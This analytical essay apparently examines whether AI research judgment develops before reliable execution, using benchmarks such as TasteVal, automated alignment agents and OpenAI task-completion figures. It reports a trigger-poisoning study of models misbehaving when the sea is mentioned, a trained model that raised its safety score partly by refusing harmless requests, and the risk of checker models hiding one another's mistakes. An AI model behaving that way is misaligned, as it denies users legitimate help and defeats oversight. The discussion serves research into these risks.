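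An informal test from 2026 compared models' plans with what alignment researchers had done, instead of using expert ratings. A model removed everything from four recent papers except each paper's main finding and the experiment behind it. Seven models then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments per paper, and Claude Opus 4.8 decided which proposals matched the experiments that had been removed. A proposal matched if it made the same change to the experiment, even if it didn't predict the result.

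This tests tactical judgment, since the paper has already settled the question. GPT-5.5 did best, recovering an average of 21 of the 36 missing findings. Fable 5 recovered about 16, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as Fable 5 on all four papers.

Results depended more on the paper than on the model. Between them, the models recovered all eight missing findings from one paper but only two of seven from another. In the harder paper, researchers trained models on a mix of ordinary recipes and recipes for poisonous fish. The trained models seemed well behaved until a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. The five findings the models missed concerned inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers ask for bad behaviour during training so that the model won't show it later without being asked. No model proposed a connection between the recipe experiment and this technique.

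A well-read model should be good at connecting two strands of alignment research, so this counts somewhat against the value of breadth. But the instructions called for the controls and follow-ups that a rigorous version of the paper would include, which may have discouraged the models from making such a connection. The paper also followed just one of many reasonable plans, and some of the models' unmatched proposals looked worthwhile.

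A model could do well on this test by remembering the papers. To check for this, the designers first asked each model whether it recognized the shortened papers. Two older models said they knew one, but a reader pointed out that this paper appeared after their training data ended. The designers then asked the models to name each paper's authors. No model could name any author of that paper, and the names they got right for the others were mostly common surnames or members of a team known for earlier work. Memory therefore probably doesn't explain the results, though knowing a paper's authors is different from knowing its experiments. The reader suggested asking for details of a paper and comparing the answers with guesses from a model too old to have seen it.

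### Outperforming researchers on fixed targets

AI systems do much better at alignment research when they have a measurable target. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again.

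The score measures how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closes. If a model scores s₀ on a benchmark before training and s afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the share closed is

c = (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of c over three to five benchmarks. A method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by exploiting a single test.

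Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

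Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts per failure, against about four human ideas. If human and machine ideas were equally good on average and varied by the same amount, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of four about 1.0, so the agents would win easily. Some of their lead would be luck in the measurements, but not all of it, since their top methods for all ten failures also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents succeeded largely by trying many ideas and measuring the results, which is possible only when results can be checked quickly. Anthropic had earlier reported that agents outperformed people on another problem with a set target, training a strong model under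 a weaker one's supervision.

The study offers only weak evidence that reading helped. On sycophancy, agents without internet access closed 29% of the gap with a literature survey and 21% without one, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than those 8 percentage points. Reading also led the agents to similar ideas, and 98% of their sycophancy methods used the same published technique.

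Starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no difference to their results, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need such guidance. But the guidance concerned which method to try, and the agents could abandon it. People had already chosen the ten failures and the benchmarks.

Those choices determined whether the agents' work was useful. When Chen and colleagues gave a team just one benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. In a longer experiment on a larger model, the highest-scoring submission got 48 points, while the best one that passed every check got 22. The 48-point model had become safer partly by refusing harmless requests. It failed the checks only because people had decided beforehand to measure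 such refusals.

An agent can do this kind of work very well without being able to choose the target. Bowkis and colleagues include deciding which research directions deserve resources among the tasks where human judgment is unreliable and the answer is hard to check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Somebody would have to recognize that such a failure was worth measuring before their agents could have a score to improve.

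## Has judgment come before reliable execution?

The claim is that AI develops good research judgment before it can reliably carry out research, so good scores on judgment alone can't confirm it. The same model would have to match experts at choosing research directions while still failing at most long projects. The claim would be wrong if models became reliable at projects lasting weeks while people still chose better directions. A model could be reliable and still fail to finish some projects, as experienced researchers do.

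### What agents finish without help

In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents complete tasks for its own researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

An agent that fails most half-day tasks isn't ready to run a project that takes months. But success fell less steeply with length than you would expect from the argument about 200 steps. If an agent makes errors at a constant rate and can't recover from them, doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success. Agents that completed 46% of the shorter tasks would then complete 21% (0.46²) of tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, but the agents completed 13%. Apparently the agents recover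 from some errors, or their errors cluster in the harder tasks.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and may hand over only the long ones that look manageable. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what people delegate may explain part of the improvement since March.

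AI agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 58% of analytical tasks, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for systems that serve finished models to users. Monitoring a run takes some judgment, because the agent has to notice when something looks wrong. So agents may already make a few small judgments more reliably than they do some kinds of programming, although monitoring may simply be easier.

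OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the central ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had found key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Infobae reports that researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

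These recollections come from a few people, who may remember their own contributions best. Still, they are some of the only evidence about strategic judgment in a leading laboratory, and they suggest that models contribute little of it. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that OpenAI's staff think they are still better than AI at picking promising directions. One pretraining researcher agreed but wasn't at all sure this would last.

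### Faster progress and short tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It thinks most of the current speed-up probably comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

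Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less by contributing on its own. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised the findings in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. This roughly matches the standard view, which predicts that models will do more and more of the work while people decide what to work on.

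But METR's figures can't show whether judgment came before reliable execution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index behind the main estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, which leaves out the choice of research question. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

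The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that benchmarks make execution look much better than it is. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the horizon at about nine minutes for real work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for impossible assignments and faulty tools. The corresponding extrapolations from METR's benchmark are about six hours, 41 times the Google figure, and about nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

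Some of that gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist in the relevant code might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, extrapolations would be only three or four times too high. The choice of an 80% success rate also matters a lot. If the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time a task doubles in length, OpenAI's two success rates for October imply a horizon of about 15 minutes at 80% but more than two hours at 50%.

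Even so, Naam is right that real work is much harder for agents than benchmark tasks. People usually take this as a reason to expect slower AI progress, but it also supports the case for early judgment, because the longer agents take to become reliable, the more time models have to develop good judgment first.

It is hard to say how much time. If the log-odds of success keep rising as fast as they did between March and October, OpenAI's agents will complete 90% of both kinds of task by early 2028. That estimate extrapolates from figures for just those two months, and agents would presumably take longer to reach 90% on projects that take weeks. But for the strong form of the claim to come true, models probably have to match experts at choosing directions within a few years.

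### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal*, the benchmark in which models propose experiments for a separate coding agent to run, provides the best evidence that AI's tactical judgment has already reached expert level. It has eight machine-learning problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each researcher, human or model, can use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. The coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, isn't told who proposed each experiment.

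Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. The models' main score is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach a score / hours the model needed to reach the same score

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the worse of the two final scores. If the expert finishes with a score that the model reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes with a score that the expert reached after 10 hours, it is 10/40, or 0.25. The overall multiplier is the geometric mean across problems, so a 4 on one problem and a 0.25 on another cancel out.

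Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight problems and the multiplier varies greatly between them. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

A model can get a multiplier of 2.3 without scoring 2.3 times as high, because progress usually slows over a run and a small lead in score can save many hours. Suppose the expert has 90% of her final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that stays ahead by a tenth of her final score matches her final score after 20 hours. It gets a multiplier of 2, although its own final score is only 10% higher. This may explain why the two trends in *TasteVal* differ so much. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before, but their final scores have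 doubled about every 15 months throughout.

The older results count against the idea that reading alone brings judgment. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03, and o1, a later OpenAI model, had 0.07. Both had read far more than any of the experts who beat them. Newer models may have read even more, but Sherburn finds that the multiplier rises with general capability, which includes reasoning and much else besides knowledge.

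### Optimisation or taste

One objection is that *TasteVal* measures skill at optimisation rather than taste. Every problem comes with a score to improve, and a patient researcher could improve it a lot by adjusting settings. To see how the models had succeeded, Sherburn had a language model compare 540 of their submissions with the literature. Some only tuned a known method, while others combined several published methods or changed the structure of one. None included a component new to the literature, and a search through about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs didn't find one either.

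But the human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% modified one. So the result shows that good combinations do well on these problems, but it doesn't show whether models would be worse than people on a problem that needed a new idea. Wide reading should also be most useful for combining published methods. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier above 0.5 were combinations, while weaker runs mostly tuned known recipes.

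The experts were better at deciding which results to believe. The best of them measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for a real improvement.

Feedback is a more serious problem for the timing claim. Part of the argument for early judgment is that choosing a direction takes one step and needs no experience. In *TasteVal*, a model sees a score after each experiment and uses it to choose the next, whereas strategic judgment gets no such feedback. Newer models seem to be better at using these scores, since 43% of Fable 5.1's runs were still improving after 30 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

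Sherburn also tested two models on versions of four problems that hid how submissions would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few problems, either fall could be due to chance. The experts could see the score, so the comparison is unfair to the models. If Opus 5.5's multiplier fell by the same proportion as Opus 5.0's, it would be about 1.1, roughly level with the experts.

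Without feedback from a score, the models had to decide what to measure, which is a little closer to strategic judgment. Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of its training data as a test, but its results there were often a poor guide to the hidden score. Opus 5.0 clearly improved on this, often building its own tests from public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden test would be.

*TasteVal* also provides weak evidence that execution came first, at least for single experiments. Human experts could rely on Opus 4.8 to carry out their experiments, but when Opus 4.8 chose the experiments itself, its multiplier was 0.84, with an interval that includes parity with the experts. Still, Opus 4.8 was apparently a capable research assistant before any model had clearly beaten the experts at directing such an assistant.

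### Where researchers went wrong

In *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, the blogger Wenbo describes how Anthropic tested a related skill in June 2026. Anthropic took records of its researchers' open-ended work with Claude and found moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed a model everything up to that moment and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, decided whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.7 won 50% of the time and Claude Mythos 60%.

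The result doesn't support Wenbo's conclusion that people's taste is no longer better than AI's, because Anthropic chose only moments when people were wrong. Suppose that every decision has one good option and one bad one, that a researcher picks the good one 90% of the time, and that a model picks at random, independently of the researcher. The model will do better on half of the researcher's wrong choices. But across all decisions, the model will do better on only 5% and the researcher on 45%. A model with no judgment could therefore score 50% on this test.

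Selection could also make the models' judgment look worse than it is. People may go wrong mainly on difficult decisions, where a model that usually judges well would struggle too. Nobody knows how large that effect is.

Another bias in the judging is that Claude had information that the researcher's step had led nowhere, whereas the model's suggestion was untried and might still work. Language models also tend to favor machine-written research questions more than experts do. If the models were all tested on the same moments, neither bias easily explains why Mythos beat Opus 4.7, so the improvement between models is better evidence than the scores.

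A model that reliably caught researchers' mistakes would be very useful even if it chose worse than they did most of the time. But a researcher doesn't know in advance which of her decisions are mistakes. If she always followed the random model's advice, she would pick the good option only half the time. Anthropic's test would need to include ordinary decisions, and the results of carrying out both suggestions, to show when she should follow a model's advice.

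### The order so far

The table lists the main results by skill. The last column compares the best models with human experts.

| Skill | Date and test | Result | Compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding earlier work | October 2025, Erdős problems | ChatGPT found published solutions to ten problems listed as open | Better than earlier human searches |
| Designing a study | From January 2026, SnyderBench | Almost every new model won most comparisons | Better than one leading scholar's published designs |
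| Correcting a wrong turn | June 2026, Anthropic's next-step test | Claude Mythos won 60% | Unclear, since the test used only human mistakes |
| Choosing experiments | October 2026, *TasteVal* | Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 | Better, with feedback |
| Choosing among safety proposals | 2026, Anthropic's *TASTE* | Best model 60%, experts about 77% | Worse |
| Choosing a question | 2026, SnyderBench | One of 19 models clearly beat the scholar's questions | Mostly worse |
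| Completing tasks of four to eight hours | October 2026, OpenAI | 35% completed without help | Probably worse |

The strong form of the claim fails so far. No model has reliably matched experts at choosing research directions, and in *IdeaTaste*, models rarely proposed what researchers later published. That test included no frontier models, and these tests all have weak reference answers, so a model might be a better judge than its scores suggest, but there is no good evidence that any model is.

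The evidence supports the narrower claim that AI has some research judgment but can't yet carry out projects reliably. Models now search the literature, design studies and choose experiments at least as well as experts in some tests, while agents still fail at most tasks that take half a day. But this comparison combines results for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 with success rates on long tasks for OpenAI's agents. A proper test would have one model choose directions and also carry out long projects in the same field.

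The dates also don't fit very well with wide knowledge being the cause. Good results did come first in finding earlier work, the task that depends most on wide knowledge. But good results in choosing experiments didn't come until 2026, years after models had that knowledge, and models are still weak at choosing questions, which depends just as much on knowing a field.

How easily someone can check an answer explains the order better. A mathematician can open a paper and see whether it contains the solution. Social scientists largely agree on what makes a study of cause and effect convincing, and an experiment in *TasteVal* produces a score. Developers can train models on tasks like these, and users can quickly discard bad output. It is much harder to check whether a question is worth asking, and models are worst at choosing questions, even though choosing one takes a single step. Long projects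 are in between, because many of their steps can be checked but the errors add up.

### What the order means for alignment research

If judgment came before reliable execution, models would recommend alignment projects and people would carry them out. People would notice when a promising idea started to fail, and their results would show whether the advice was good. But a team that can complete 20 projects a year would still complete about 20, even if a model had picked them from thousands. If the systems the team studied were improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic's models, the team might not keep up even with better projects.

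If judgment comes last, which is closer to the present situation, models will do most of the work and people will have to steer them. Human attention is then the limit. Let h be the share of a project's work that people must do themselves, such as choosing the question and checking the conclusions, and let models do the rest s times as fast. If nothing can be done in parallel, the whole project goes

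1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times as fast. With h at 20%, models that work 20 times as fast speed up the project by a factor of about 4.2, and no model, however fast, can speed it up by more than 5. Reducing the human share from 20% to 10% would raise that limit to 10.

Researchers' attention is already getting scarce at OpenAI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that daily agent use per researcher has risen from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only supervising could once have given each agent workday 16 hours of attention, but could now give it about 84 minutes. More than a tenth of researchers have run at least 16 agents at once. Some of this work needs little supervision, but TechRadar reports that tasks agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work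 to correct.

People would have to focus on the decisions where a mistake does the most damage. In alignment that is usually the choice of target, since a high score on the wrong target is useless. Checking every line of code would leave them too little time for this. But having other models check the code requires trusting that those models neither share the first model's mistakes nor hide them.

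There may not be much time to work out how to do this. When Sherburn put the recent *TasteVal* trend into the AI Futures group's model, the median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. He calls this a naive extrapolation, and the 2028 date will be too early if AI improves more slowly at choosing problems than at choosing experiments.

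The worst case may be models that seem to judge well but don't. Researchers would have reason to trust them because the models would be excellent at the parts of research that people can check. If several laboratories relied on similar models, the same errors would shape all their plans, and checking with a second model might not reveal them.

Such errors would be hard to discover because nobody sees how the projects a model advises against would have turned out. Suppose models consistently underrate one approach to alignment. Laboratories stop working on it, so no new results appear in its favour, while papers accumulate on the approaches models recommend. Later models are trained on those papers and repeat the mistake with more confidence. The advice could look successful throughout if some of the recommended projects worked.

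Laboratories could guard against this by carrying out a random sample of the proposals that models rate poorly. The sample needn't be large. If 30% of the preferred projects succeed and the rejected ones are just as good, the chance that ten rejected projects all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Even one or two successes would suggest that the models were missing something. People would have to draw the sample at random, because a model choosing it might avoid the approach it underrates.

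This safeguard works only if someone can tell which projects succeeded. In drug research or chip design, a trial or a measurement can usually show that. Alignment often has no such test, so researchers might complete ten projects that the models had rejected and still learn very little about whether the models were right.
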